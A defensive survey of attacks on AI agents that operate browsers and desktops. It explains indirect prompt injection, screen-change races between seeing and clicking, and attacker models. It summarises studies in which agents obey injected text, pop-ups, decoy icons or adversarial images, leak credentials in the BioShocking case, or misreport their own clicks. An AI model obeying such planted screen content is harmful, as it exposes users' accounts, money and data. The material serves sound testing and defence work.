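# Prompt injection and changing screens: securing AI agents that operate live graphical interfaces

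## How a computer-use agent sees, decides and clicks

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a browser, desktop or phone through its graphical interface, using clicks and keystrokes. It uses a large language model, which usually accepts images as well as text. An ordinary program captures the screen, sends it to the model and carries out the action the model chooses. These agents are useful for working with systems that software can only access through a graphical interface, such as an old vendor portal or an internal dashboard, and for everyday tasks like filling in forms and comparing prices.

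Anyone who can affect the screen can therefore affect the agent. Web pages, emails and advertisements come from strangers, and the agent often reads them while logged in to its user's accounts. One problem is indirect prompt injection, in which a stranger's text on the screen can affect the model as if the user had written it. A separate problem is that the screen can change after the agent looks but before it clicks, so the click does something the agent didn't intend. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. Both can occur when, for example, a user asks an agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs at most $600.

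### The products of late 2026

The large AI companies now mostly put their agents inside the browser that people already use. OpenAI had tried building its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, which it launched for macOS in October 2025. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* said Atlas would stop working on August 9, 2026, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reported in October that it had. James Sun of OpenAI said that getting people to change browsers had proved much harder than adding features to the one they used, according to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*. The ChatGPT extension for Chrome, open to all ChatGPT plans, now fills in forms, sends messages and downloads files in the user's own tabs. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* also lists a plugin that operates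 desktop applications and a browser inside the ChatGPT app. The choice between them affects security because the extension can act on sites where the user is already signed in, whereas the built-in browser has separate cookies and logins, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

Anthropic offers Claude in Chrome on every paid plan. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Claude no longer waits for approval of each step by default. Instead, an automatic classifier compares each action with the user's request and blocks it if the two do not match. Google's counterpart, Chrome's auto browse feature, can book event tickets and asks for confirmation before some sensitive tasks, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Chrome can turn your desktop or Android device*. McNeal (2026) reported on December 4, in *Chrome’s auto browse feature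 is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, that Google was extending it to AI Plus subscribers in the United States and India. Perplexity's Comet browser competes with both products. Developers can also build their own agents from open-source projects such as Browser-Use and UI-TARS, or from tools Anthropic sells through its API.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose the agent has searched for the flight, and the browser shows a fare of $580 with a Buy button below it. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for Claude's control of a desktop, describes the cycle that follows. The program around the model captures the screen as an image and adds it to the conversation, which also holds the user's request and the earlier steps. The model processes the whole conversation, compares $580 with the limit of $600 and returns a short structured command to left-click at a given pixel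 position in the screenshot. The program turns the command into a mouse event on the machine. It then captures the screen again, perhaps showing a payment form or an error message, and the next turn starts with that image. The loop ends when the model answers in text without requesting an action, or when the program reaches its limit on turns.

The model doesn't operate the machine directly, and it receives screenshots rather than a continuous view of the screen. It misses anything that happens between two screenshots unless the event leaves a trace in the second.

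Some agents check the screen less than once per action. Anthropic lets the model return several actions together, such as clicking a field, typing and then taking a new screenshot. The program runs them in order and stops at the first one that fails. But it can't detect that a click landed on the wrong button, so it would run the rest of the batch. Anthropic advises developers who want a person to confirm consequential steps to ask before each action in the batch, because one batch can complete a multistep operation.

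*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which covers agents in general, divides the cycle more finely into eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. Many systems skip some of them. For an agent at a screen, the most important division is between choosing an action and carrying it out, since an attacker can interfere with either.

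### What the agent observes

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the observations of browser agents into three kinds. The first is the screenshot, which shows the page as a person would see it, including pictures, advertisements and any window on top. The model has to find what it needs, such as a Buy button, in the image. Agents that operate a whole desktop often use screenshots because they work for every application.

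An agent can also read a page as structured text instead of a screenshot. A browser draws each page from the DOM, an internal tree of the page's elements. It also uses the DOM to build an accessibility tree, a plainer description that screen readers for blind users rely on. For the fare page, this tree would list a heading, a price and a button labeled "Buy". Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the documentation for the company's browser-only counterpart to desktop control, notes that reading the tree of a typical page often costs less than processing a screenshot. But the tree often has no useful entry for embedded video, remote desktops or interfaces that a page paints as one image.

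Hybrid agents, such as the browser tool, take both the tree and the screenshot. The tree supplies exact names, and the screenshot shows how the page actually looks.

The kind of observation also determines what a stranger can put in front of the model. The DOM may hold text that never appears on the screen, so an agent that reads the DOM can take in words that its user would never notice. A screenshot leaves out this hidden text but includes words that are part of an image. A hybrid agent can take in both kinds of text.

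### Two ways to click

A coordinate-based action is a click aimed at a position on the screen, whatever is there when the click arrives. If a banner pushes the fare page down, a click meant for Buy may hit the banner. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents on Android, points out that the system delivers a tap to whichever component currently occupies those coordinates, and that the agents do not check which app receives it.

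An element-based action names its target instead. In Playwright, a browser-automation framework, the agent first takes a snapshot of the page that gives every element a reference. If the Submit button's reference is e12, the agent presses it by requesting a click on e12, which works even if the button has moved. Anthropic recommends using references wherever the page has a usable tree and coordinates elsewhere.

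References also go out of date. In Anthropic's tool, a reference stays valid until the tab loads another page or its DOM changes materially, and the developer's own program has to detect expired references and return an error. Even if a reference is still valid, clicking the button may not have the same result as before. For example, the price above a Buy button can rise from $580 to $640 while the button remains the same element with the same tag.

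### Why a model can mistake content for instructions

In indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in content that the agent reads while working for its user. The ticket agent's user types nothing malicious. The attacker puts the instructions on the fare page, perhaps in a review below the price, and the model receives them when the agent looks at the page.

The weakness comes from how the model receives its input. The user's request, the developer's rules and everything captured from the screen arrive as one sequence, and the model computes its next output from all of it. In Anthropic's interface, for example, the program sends each screenshot back in a message with the user's role, the same role that carried the original request. Only a label on the block marks it as the result of an action, and that label is itself part of the input. Training can teach a model to give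 less authority to text under such a label, but this is a learned tendency that no rule in the machinery enforces. A database can accept a command and its values through separate channels, so that no value ever runs as a command, but a language model has no such second channel.

Better labels would not solve the problem, because an agent has to follow some of the instructions on a page. "Choose a seat before you pay" is an instruction from a third party, and an agent that ignored it could not buy the ticket. An instruction to confirm the booking on another site could be an attack, but it has the same grammatical form. To tell the two apart, the model must judge whether the step serves the user's request, and it can judge wrongly. Training has made such mistakes rarer. In Anthropic's own tests, 3.8% of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 5 succeeded without further safeguards, and none succeeded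 with them. The company still warns developers that Claude sometimes follows instructions on a page that conflict with theirs.

### The race between checking and acting

TOCTOU predates AI agents by decades, and the classic case involves files. On a Unix system, a program with high privileges sometimes handles a file on behalf of an ordinary user. It first checks, by the file's name, that the user may write to it, then opens the file by the same name. Between the two steps, the user replaces the file with a symbolic link, which points to another file that only the administrator may change. The program then writes to the protected file, even though the check was correct when it ran.

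Jiang and colleagues explain that the fault arises because a name is not a stable reference to a particular file. Operating systems offer two main remedies. A program can open the file at the start and use that same handle for every later operation, or it can use a single system call that checks and acts in one indivisible step.

For a computer-use agent, the check is the captured screen and the model's reasoning about it, and the use is the click. The time between the capture and the click is the observation-to-action gap. It lasts seconds, much longer than a file operation takes. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) reports a mean gap of 6.51 seconds over ten desktop tasks. Browsers have no standard way for an outside program to freeze a page while it decides what to do, and modern sites depend on being able to update themselves. An element reference partly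 helps because it identifies which button to click, but the price shown on the page can still change before the click.

Jiang and colleagues give the problem an exact form. Let s_c be the state of the page at the check, s_u its state at the use, and Bind(a, s) the element or value that action a refers to in state s. A vulnerability occurs when

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

The second condition matters because pages change constantly and most changes don't affect the agent's target. The click on Buy is still right if a news ticker moves at the edge of the fare page. But if the price has risen to $640, the click breaks the user's limit and is a stale action, because it was right for the screen the agent saw but is wrong for the one it acts on. Xu's definition is narrower, requiring a different element, controlled by the attacker, to occupy the clicked position. It would not cover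 the price change, so the broader definition is safer for anyone who lets an agent spend money.

The screen can change by accident. In an example from Qian and colleagues, an incoming phone call covers a messaging app just as the agent taps Send, and the tap answers the call. In a TOCTOU attack, an attacker causes such a change on purpose.

The gap can also span several turns. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Mind the Gap* (2025), studies agents that call software tools and places the danger between an action that reads a state and a later action that relies on it. The ticket agent may read the fare on one page, enter the passenger's name on the next and pay on a third. A fresh screenshot before the final click does not help if the payment page omits the total and the model relies on the $580 it read earlier.

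### Three attackers

What an attacker can do depends on which part of the screen they control. The least powerful attacker can only post a review, comment or listing on someone else's site, or send an email that the agent will open. Sites normally remove scripts from user submissions, so this attacker is limited to text and perhaps a picture, and mainly targets the agent's reasoning. This is not a great handicap, since Shahriar and colleagues found that most attacks in the literature they surveyed target the stages where the model reasons and selects an action, and that most succeed without inside knowledge of the system. Timing is much harder for this attacker. A marketplace seller could raise a price while an agent is selecting its next action, but would have to guess when to do it.

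In the threat model of Jiang and colleagues, the attacker runs a site that the agent reaches through a search result, an advertisement or a link, and controls the site's layout, scripts, timers and server responses. The attacker can plant instructions in the page, but can also change what a click does without interfering with the agent's reasoning, by moving another button under the pointer or updating the price a few seconds after the page loads. An advertiser whose material appears in a frame on someone else's page usually has less control, though the contents of the frame can still change. A model that never followed instructions from untrusted text would still be exposed to these changes, because they don't depend on such text.

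The third attacker has an app or program on the same device. Qian and colleagues assume an ordinary Android app with none of the permissions that Android classes as dangerous. The app shows the agent a harmless screen, waits until the agent has looked at it, and then brings a different app to the front, so that the agent's tap lands on a button the attacker chose. They contrast this with prompt injection, which corrupts the agent's decision. In their attack, the decision is correct for the last screen the agent saw, but the screen has changed by the time the agent acts. A monitor that searches the model's reasoning for signs of manipulation would find none. The two methods can also be combined, and to get past confirmation dialogs the researchers had to mislead the agent about what it was confirming.

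On desktops, Xu assumes the attacker has a program running in the user's own session without administrator rights. This could be an installed application, a browser extension or a compromised software component. In his experiments, the agent reported pressing the order button when its click had gone to a window the attacker had raised over the button. How much this adds to the attacker's power depends on the system. Android isolates apps from one another, so an app that cannot send messages or delete another app's files gains a great deal by redirecting the agent's clicks. A program on a conventional Linux desktop can often read and delete the user's files already, and under the older X11 display system it can usually generate its own clicks. There, the agent is most useful to an attacker with narrower access, such as through a browser extension that can alter only one site's pages.

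## Finding the places where a stranger can put instructions on the screen

Each of these attackers can write to a different part of the agent's input, so securing an agent starts with listing those parts. It is safer to record everything the model receives during a range of ordinary tasks than to rely on a single screenshot, which shows only one moment of one task. This includes any page text, tab titles, filenames and error messages that accompany the images. The next step is to ask who could have written each item.

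Even familiar apps often show content from strangers. In *MIRAGE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 96 screenshots from ten popular mobile apps, including Amazon, WhatsApp and TikTok, and used a vision model to mark the regions that hold users' content. It marked posts, comments, reviews, chat messages, usernames, names of uploaded files, photos and videos. After text recognition and a check by a second model, 628 regions remained, or about 6.5 per screen. That is probably high for mobile screens in general, since the researchers only used screens with at least one such region. They also counted empty comment boxes, which an outsider can't normally fill. The list is still useful because it includes usernames and filenames, which are also text from strangers.

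Some of this text, such as a review, affects an agent only if the agent visits the page it appears on. Emails and calendar invitations go to a particular person, and the sender needs only an address. Some calendars show an invitation before the recipient accepts it. Advertisers can pay to appear on a site that the user trusts. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2025) describes three ways to put a pop-up in front of an agent: buying an ad slot, injecting a script into a vulnerable site, or sending a clickable image by email.

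### What each kind of observation lets through

Whether an item reaches the model depends on how the agent observes the screen.

| Input | Screenshot | DOM or browser accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|
| Posts, comments, reviews, usernames, filenames | The part scrolled into view | Usually the whole loaded text |
| Emails and calendar invitations | As displayed | In web apps, sometimes with text the reader can't see |
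| Advertisements | Yes | If the tool reads inside frames |
| Pop-ups on a page | Yes | Yes, including any alternative text |
| System notifications | If the capture covers the whole desktop or phone | No |
| Words inside an image | Yes | Only if the alternative text repeats them |
| Image patterns without words | Yes | No |
| Hidden page text | No | In the DOM, yes; in the accessibility tree, sometimes |

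The last row varies because a page can hide text in several ways. Browsers normally leave text out of the accessibility tree if the page has set it not to display. But the tree keeps labels written for screen readers, and it may keep text that the page has moved beyond the edge of the window. An attacker who controls a page can put instructions in either.

An agent that sees only screenshots avoids all of this. Guo and colleagues point out that earlier attacks that insert elements into a page's HTML don't apply to mobile agents of this type. However, text in tiny print or a faint color still appears in the screenshot, even if a person would overlook it. Switching from the DOM to screenshots also adds every picture on the page to the places where a stranger can put instructions, and capturing the whole desktop adds notifications from other apps. A hybrid agent, which reads both the DOM and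 screenshots, is exposed to instructions in either one.

### Text that poses as part of the task

The simplest attack is a sentence that looks like the next step of the user's task. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the user wants reviews about battery life, and one review directs the agent to the button that adds the product to the cart. The review looks much like the ordinary guidance an agent has to follow.

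The researchers built a program to produce such cases automatically. For each marked region, one model writes a harmless goal for the user and a text that fits the region and serves the attacker's aim. The program discards texts that read as explicit commands. An image editor then draws the text into the screenshot in the app's own style, and another model rejects flawed images. The program produced 1,111 screenshots covering eleven aims, such as making the agent wait, open an outside link or grant a permission. Five general vision models each received a screenshot and a goal and returned one action. The attack succeeded if the model returned the attacker's action instead of the one the goal called for.

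Success rates ranged from 23.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B to 30.2% for GPT-4o mini. The attacker's aim mattered much more than the model. On average, the models followed 72% of instructions to wait and 40% of texts promoting an outside link, but only 20% of requests for a permission and 8% of requests to go back a step. The researchers attribute this to apps often displaying instructions to wait or to tap somewhere to continue, which makes such texts look like ordinary guidance. Success rates also varied by app, averaging 43% on Amazon and 20% on TikTok, which shows less text from users at a time.

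Some of these successes may be ordinary mistakes. The program wrote each goal so that at least three regions on the screen were plausible places to tap, including the regions available for attack. An agent could tap the attacker's review because the user's goal allowed it. The researchers didn't run the same goals on clean screenshots, which would have shown how often this happens. The result for waiting is more convincing, since none of the goals called for waiting. The test covers only a single step, whereas benchmarks such as VPI-Bench and RedTeamCUA test agents on whole tasks.

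Injected text is hard to filter out by its appearance. Guo and colleagues asked a small vision model whether each screenshot was authentic, and it caught 58.7% of the attacks but also rejected 36.5% of the clean screens, too many for a usable filter. They also found no relation between how realistic a screenshot looked and how many of the models it misled (a rank correlation of −0.03). This is weaker evidence, because the realism scores came from a language model that rated most of the screenshots highly, which left little variation to correlate. Attacks also don't need to look real to work. On three apps that also appeared in an older study, the older study's attacks were less realistic but succeeded 5 to 21 percentage points more often.

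### A fictional frame

An attacker can also mislead the agent about the situation it is in. In June 2026 the security vendor LayerX published an attack of this kind called BioShocking. The user asks the agent to solve a puzzle on a web page, and the puzzle rewards wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once the agent has learned this rule, the page displays instructions to open another address and copy the contents of a text box. The address redirects to a code repository that belongs to the user's employer, where the user is already signed in, and the text box contains login credentials.

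LayerX tested ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Claude's extension for Chrome. All six copied the credentials from a harmless test file and gave them to the attacker's page. LayerX argues that a model's safety training applies to what the model takes to be the real world, and that a game with absurd rules makes the model treat its actions as having no real consequences.

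A simpler explanation is that the user had asked the agent to win the game, and copying the text was the winning move, so the malicious step appeared to serve the user's request. The Hacker News (2026) similarly attributes the attack to page text and user instructions reaching the agent as one stream. LayerX didn't report what happens if a page with an ordinary puzzle makes the same demand, so its demonstration can't show which explanation is right. LayerX also didn't report a success rate.

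The redirect matters as much as the story, because it takes the agent from the attacker's site to one where the user has an account. Browsers' same-origin policy stops a script on one site from reading another site's pages, but it doesn't stop an agent that can open both. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), an analysis by the security company Trail of Bits, recommends extending the policy to agents. Because an agent can move between sites, the harm that any input in the inventory can do depends on every account the agent can reach, including those unrelated to the page.

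LayerX sent its reports to the companies between October 2025 and January 2026, so the tests don't describe the products of late 2026. LayerX said that OpenAI had fixed the problem in Atlas, Anthropic's patch had failed and Perplexity had closed the report without acting (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). The three smaller companies had not replied.

### Pop-ups that a person would dismiss

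Most people close a suspicious pop-up without reading it. Agents have a harder choice because they can't close every pop-up. A cookie notice or a seat-selection window may also cover the page, and the agent has to deal with it before continuing the task.

Zhang and colleagues ran the best-known test of this weakness on models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They added pop-ups to 50 easy desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and 72 easy web tasks from VisualWebArena. Each pop-up held a short summary of the user's request, an instruction to click at the pop-up's position, and a label that made it look like a button. For agents that also read the accessibility tree, the researchers repeated the message in the alternative text. On average, 92.7% of the agents' actions on OSWorld and 73.1% on VisualWebArena were clicks on the pop-up.

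These historical figures come from tests in which the attacker knew what the user had asked for. In a follow-up test, a model had to guess the request from what was on the screen. The rate at which GPT-4 Turbo clicked the pop-up on desktop tasks fell from 93.3% to 53.9% when it saw only screenshots, and from 91.8% to 34.4% when it also read the tree. For GPT-4o on web tasks, the rate fell from 62.1% to 8.0%. Counting every click also raised the headline numbers, because clicking the pop-up had no effect and an agent that got stuck could click it again at every step.

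The results varied with the type of observation, which matters when choosing one. When the researchers replaced the summary of the request with a fake virus warning, GPT-4 Turbo still clicked in 90.0% of steps with screenshots alone, but in only 58.3% when it also had the tree. They suspect that safety training on text helped the model once it received the warning as text. In another test, they left the picture unchanged but emptied its alternative text, and the click rate of the agent with the tree fell from 91.8% to 68.1%. The tree can therefore make an agent more cautious or give the attacker a second way to persuade it, depending on its text.

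Newer models still accept misleading pop-ups. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) includes 50 pop-up tasks in its benchmark of desktop agents. A model wrote a misleading message to fit each task, and the agent could accept or reject it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted in 94% of the tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus in 44%, so two models from the same company and generation can differ by about a factor of two. Six open models accepted in 92% to 100%, and systems in which GPT-5 planned the work and another model handled the screen accepted in 86% to 100%. These rates can't be compared with Zhang and colleagues' to establish a trend, because Ding and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent accepted in any of three runs, while Zhang and colleagues counted single steps. Anthropic has since released newer models, which need their own tests.

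### Harmless elements that draw the click away

An attack doesn't have to contain an instruction. An extra icon near the correct button can be enough to make the agent click in the wrong place, and a filter that looks for malicious content won't catch it because the icon itself is harmless.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, tested this on 885 screenshots, each with a one-step instruction and a known target. Given a screenshot, a vision model suggested up to three icons and where to put them, for example a lookalike on the opposite side of a toolbar. A program then pasted in the closest matches from a large collection of real icons. It rejected icons that covered the target or looked almost identical to it, because those would have made the test trivial. If the agent still clicked correctly, the search kept the most promising version and added more icons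 to it, for up to five rounds with three proposals in each.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most robust of the 19 models tested, missed the target on 22.24% of the screenshots it had handled correctly without added icons. With randomly chosen and placed icons, the miss rate was about 3.23%. Most of the misses were clicks on an added icon, so clutter alone doesn't explain them. The icons came from a search against a different model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, and icons chosen against a third model worked almost as well, at 21.91%. An attacker could therefore prepare icons on a free model and use them against a commercial one.

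The 22.24% is the share of screenshots on which at least one of up to fifteen attempts worked. After the first round of three attempts it was 7.03%, so an attacker with a single try would do worse. The attacker also needs control over the page. Someone who posts a review can't place an icon beside the Buy button, but the site's owner or a malicious browser extension can. A misplaced click does harm only if it lands on something consequential, such as a button for a more expensive ticket on a fare page.

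Larger models were safer within the general-purpose Qwen3-VL family, where the miss rate fell from about 38% for the smallest model to 25% for the largest. But OpenCUA-32B, which was trained specifically to operate interfaces, did worse than its 7B version. The researchers suggest that such training may teach a model to rely on an icon's shape and position, which the added icons imitate.

### Images that carry no readable text

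A vision model converts an image into numbers, and small changes to the pixels can alter those numbers in ways that have no meaning for a person. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate which changes produce a chosen output. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used this method to make agents type terminal commands, such as ones that copy a private key or delete a folder.

They started with an ordinary image of 700 by 500 pixels and adjusted it to solve

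minimize over δ: average over i of L(m(i ⊕ δ), s\*), with every pixel value of δ within 0.1255 of δ₀.

Here i is a screenshot, δ is the altered image, and i ⊕ δ is the screenshot with δ pasted in at a fixed position. The model m receives this picture, and L measures how far its output is from the attacker's command s\*. The original image is δ₀, and each pixel value in δ can differ from it by at most 0.1255 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 32 of 256 levels. The calculation adjusts the pixels in small steps until the model reliably produces the command.

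The researchers then put the images on web pages they controlled and had agents visit them during harmless tasks. They combined fifteen malicious aims, two pages and four tasks into 120 cases and ran each case on five models, for a total of 600 runs. They measured success at three points. In 84.5% of runs, the model's output contained the full command. In 47.0%, the action parser, the program that turns the output into clicks and keystrokes, recognized the intended action. In 20.3%, the machine changed as the attacker wanted, for example because a file was copied or a service stopped.

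Many attacks failed before taking full effect because models wrapped the command in explanations, misclicked or went back to the user's task. UI-TARS-1.5-7B produced the command every time but never caused the intended change. With Qwen3.5-4B, 55.8% of the attacks took full effect. A study that measured only the model's output would therefore have ranked the safest of the five systems as the most dangerous. The mobile and icon studies call for the same caution because they measure only the agent's first action. In some successful runs, the agent carried out the command and then continued the user's task, so a user who checked only the final result might have noticed nothing.

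These images are less practical than the other attacks. The attacker needs the model's internal weights, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish, and Zhang and colleagues note that attacks of this type transfer less well to closed models. Position was also critical. In a control test, the image produced the command in 11 of 12 trials at its original place and in none of 96 trials at eight other positions, so an attacker who can't control where an advertisement appears would have difficulty. The tasks also favored the attack, since all four already required the agent to open a terminal. But for anyone running an open model with terminal access, every image from an outsider belongs in the inventory, whether or not it contains words, as do video frames and sound if the agent receives them.

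### An inventory for the ticket-buying agent

Suppose the ticket agent operates the user's whole desktop and also reads the DOM of each page. It can open the user's calendar to check the travel dates and the inbox to find the booking confirmation. The last column of the table lists the harm to plan for if an attacker succeeds, regardless of how likely it is.

| Input | Who can write it | What it could make the agent do |
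|---|---|---|
| Search results | Anyone who gets a page ranked or pays for a placement | Enter passenger and card details on a fake booking site |
| Reviews below the fare | Any customer with an account | Wait until the fare expires, or follow a link to another seller |
| Reviewers' usernames | Any customer with an account | The same, with less room for text |
| Advertisements | Anyone who buys a slot | Leave the site, or take the advertisement for the Buy button |
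| Pop-ups | The site's owner, an advertiser, or someone who has injected a script | Accept unwanted insurance, or install a program |
| Buttons and icons | The site's owner or a malicious browser extension | Click a more expensive fare |
| Hidden page text | The site's owner, or a contributor if the site allows such formatting | Open the inbox and copy a message into a form |
| Photos and logos | The seller, an advertiser, or a customer who uploads pictures | Follow words in the picture; with an open model and a terminal, run a command |
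| Emails | Anyone who knows the address | "Correct" the booking through a link, or send a login code to a stranger |
| Calendar invitations | Anyone who knows the address | Buy a ticket for the wrong date, or open a link in the description |
| Notifications | A contact, an installed app, or a site with permission to send them | Open a message and follow the instructions in it |

The list depends on how the agent is set up. If the user states the travel dates in the request, the agent doesn't need the calendar. If the agent captures only the booking tab, notifications no longer reach it. If it stops reading the DOM, it no longer receives the hidden text, but the reviews, advertisements and pictures remain on the list because the agent has to look at the fare page to buy the ticket.

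## Testing an agent against injected instructions and training it on its failures

An inventory lists the places where strangers can put content in front of an agent. To measure how often the agent would act on instructions in those places, a tester plants some there, gives the agent ordinary work and records what it does. The result depends heavily on which tasks the tester chooses, how the attacks are written and what counts as a success.

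### Setting up a test

The tester starts with tasks that real users assign and checks that the agent can complete them when nobody interferes, because an agent that fails at everything would otherwise look secure. The tasks should also vary in how well an injected instruction fits in with them. In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) put malicious emails in an inbox and tested an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent attempted the attacker's task in 96.67% of cases when it had to reply to the harmless emails, but in 16.67% when it only had to summarize them. Replying already involves sending messages, so the attacker's request looked like part of the job. Similarly, a tester who only asked the ticket agent to compare fares would underestimate the risk once it starts buying tickets.

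Testers should put the injection where an outsider could really put it. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker write only in forum comments, chat messages and shared files. The attacker can't change the user's request or the agent's own instructions, and doesn't know what the user has asked for. The injected text therefore fits the topic of the page, such as how to install a certain program, because that is probably what brought the agent there. The test runs on a virtual Ubuntu desktop connected to private copies of web services, so the researchers can let an attack run to its end and then restore the machine. They leave out pop-ups because ordinary users of a site can't create them, while Cao and colleagues include them as advertisements. The inventory for a particular agent shows whether its tests should include pop-ups.

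A test can start on the page that contains the injection or at the beginning of the user's task. Starting on the page shows how the model reacts once it reads the instruction. Starting at the beginning of the task is closer to actual use, but a low attack success rate may then only mean that the agent didn't reach the page. When Liao and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same 50 tasks both ways, every attack succeeded when the agent started on the page, and half succeeded when it had to find the page itself.

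The tester also needs a definition of harm that a program can check, such as a deleted file, a stopped service or a private document in the attacker's account. Liao and colleagues wrote 24 such goals for the attacker, with scripts that inspect the machine afterward. Cao and colleagues had three language models read the record of each run and took a majority vote. The vote matched human judgments on whether the agent had attempted the attacker's task in 98% of cases, and on whether it had completed the task in 95%. This method is more flexible, but the record may contain the injected text, which could mislead the judges as well as the agent.

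Checking only the machine's final state can also miss some harms. *Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel agent that refused a malicious request for a card number, but only after opening the profile that contained it. A test should therefore log what the agent reads and sends as well as what it changes. For the ticket agent, harm could mean a charge above $600, card details entered on any site other than the airline's, or inbox text in an outgoing form. A dummy payment account and a record of network traffic would reveal all of these.

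A model can respond differently to the same screen, so testers have to run each case several times and state how they combined the results. Cao and colleagues average the results of three runs. Liao and colleagues count an attack as successful if it works in at least one of three runs. An attack with a 30% chance of success in each independent run would score 30% under the first rule and about 66% under the second.

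Testers should report the attempt rate and the attack success rate separately. The attempt rate is the share of test runs in which the agent tries to carry out the injected task, whether or not it finishes. The attack success rate is the share in which the attacker achieves their goal, as the study defines it. Testers should also report how often the agent still completes the user's task, since an agent can avoid every attack by refusing to work.

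### Agents that try and fail

The main RedTeamCUA test has 864 cases. It pairs each of nine ordinary tasks, such as installing software or setting up a project, with each of the attacker's 24 goals. Each pair has four versions, because the user's request can be vague or detailed and the injection can be in plain language or code. The agents began on the page with the injection.

| Agent | Attempt rate | Attack success rate |
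|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| OpenAI's Operator, with a user who approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| OpenAI's Operator, with a user who stops flagged steps | 14.1% | 7.6% |

Many attacks failed because the agent wasn't skilled enough to finish them. Stealing data takes the most steps, because the agent has to find a file, copy its contents and send them somewhere. No agent stole data through the forum or the shared storage, but GPT-4o tried in 88% of the forum cases and 73% of the storage cases. Through the chat service, where sending something is easier, it succeeded in 30% of cases. A tester who looked only at the forum's success rates would have concluded that the data was safe.

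Newer models have more of the skill needed to carry out an attack. Liao and colleagues took the 50 cases in which attacks had worked most often and had several generations of Claude work through them from the start of the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out the attack in 50% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 60% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 83%. The rate then fell back to 50% with Claude Opus 4.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 had the same rate for different reasons. The older model never reached the injection in 15 cases and couldn't finish the attack in seven more. Opus 4.6 always reached the injection. It recognized the attack and continued with the user's task in 25 cases and carried out the attack in the other 25, so lack of skill never protected the user. These were the most dangerous cases in the collection, so 50% is not an estimate of the risk in ordinary use.

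VPI-Bench shows how much the result depends on where the injection appears. Cao and colleagues built 306 cases on copies of five services: Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client. The attack appeared in a pop-up on the first three and in a message on the other two. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with control of a whole computer. They also tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the open-source Browser-Use framework.

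Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted only 5.6% of the attacks on the Amazon copy and 1.1% on the BBC copy, but it attempted 53.9% on Messenger and completed nearly all of those. It explicitly recognized about two-thirds of the attacks on the Booking.com and BBC copies, but fewer than 16% in email. A message asking someone to do something looks ordinary, unlike a pop-up on a news site. A tester therefore has to try each kind of entry in the inventory, because resistance to one is weak evidence of resistance to another.

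The six Browser-Use agents attempted at least 94.7% of the attacks on the three sites with pop-ups. Cao and colleagues compare them with the two agents that had Anthropic's built-in protection, and conclude that the protection helps. On the Amazon copy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 31.7% of the attacks under Anthropic's framework and 100% under Browser-Use. But on Messenger, the same model completed more attacks with the protection (46.2%) than without it (16.7%). The two groups also faced different cases, because only the agents under Anthropic's framework had access to local files and commands, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the protection.

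### Harm without a planted instruction

An agent can do harm even if nobody has tried to inject instructions. A user may ask it to log in at an address that turns out to be a phishing site, or to forward a document that contains passwords. Ding and colleagues, whose pop-up tasks appeared in the last section, built most of their OS-Blind benchmark from such situations. In all 300 tasks, the user's request is harmless. The benchmark counts entering personal details on a phishing site as harm, but not just opening the site.

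Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in at least one of three runs on 73.0% of the tasks, and most other systems did so on more than 90%. The rate fell sharply when the researchers rewrote the same tasks as openly malicious requests, so the models were better at recognizing a malicious request than a harmful situation. Refusals also came mostly in the first few steps, before the agent had seen much of the situation. When one model divided the work and Claude 4.5 Sonnet operated the screen, the rate rose to as much as 92.7%, because a subtask such as "fill in this form" doesn't show what the whole job would lead to.

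The overall rate includes categories such as harassment and misinformation, which concern what an agent produces for its own user. The 64 phishing tasks are more relevant to defending against outsiders. Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed 75.0% of them and Claude 4.5 Opus failed 57.8%. The ticket agent could fail in the same way by typing a card number into a fake airline site that contained no injected instruction. The attempt rates in OS-Blind can't be compared with those in VPI-Bench, because Ding and colleagues count any task the agent doesn't explicitly refuse as an attempt.

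### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters an agent

Most benchmarks use fixed attack texts. Developers can train their models to resist them, and a filter can learn their typical wording. But a real attacker whose first text fails can write another. An adaptive attacker, which may be a person or a program, revises its attack after seeing how the agent or its defense responded.

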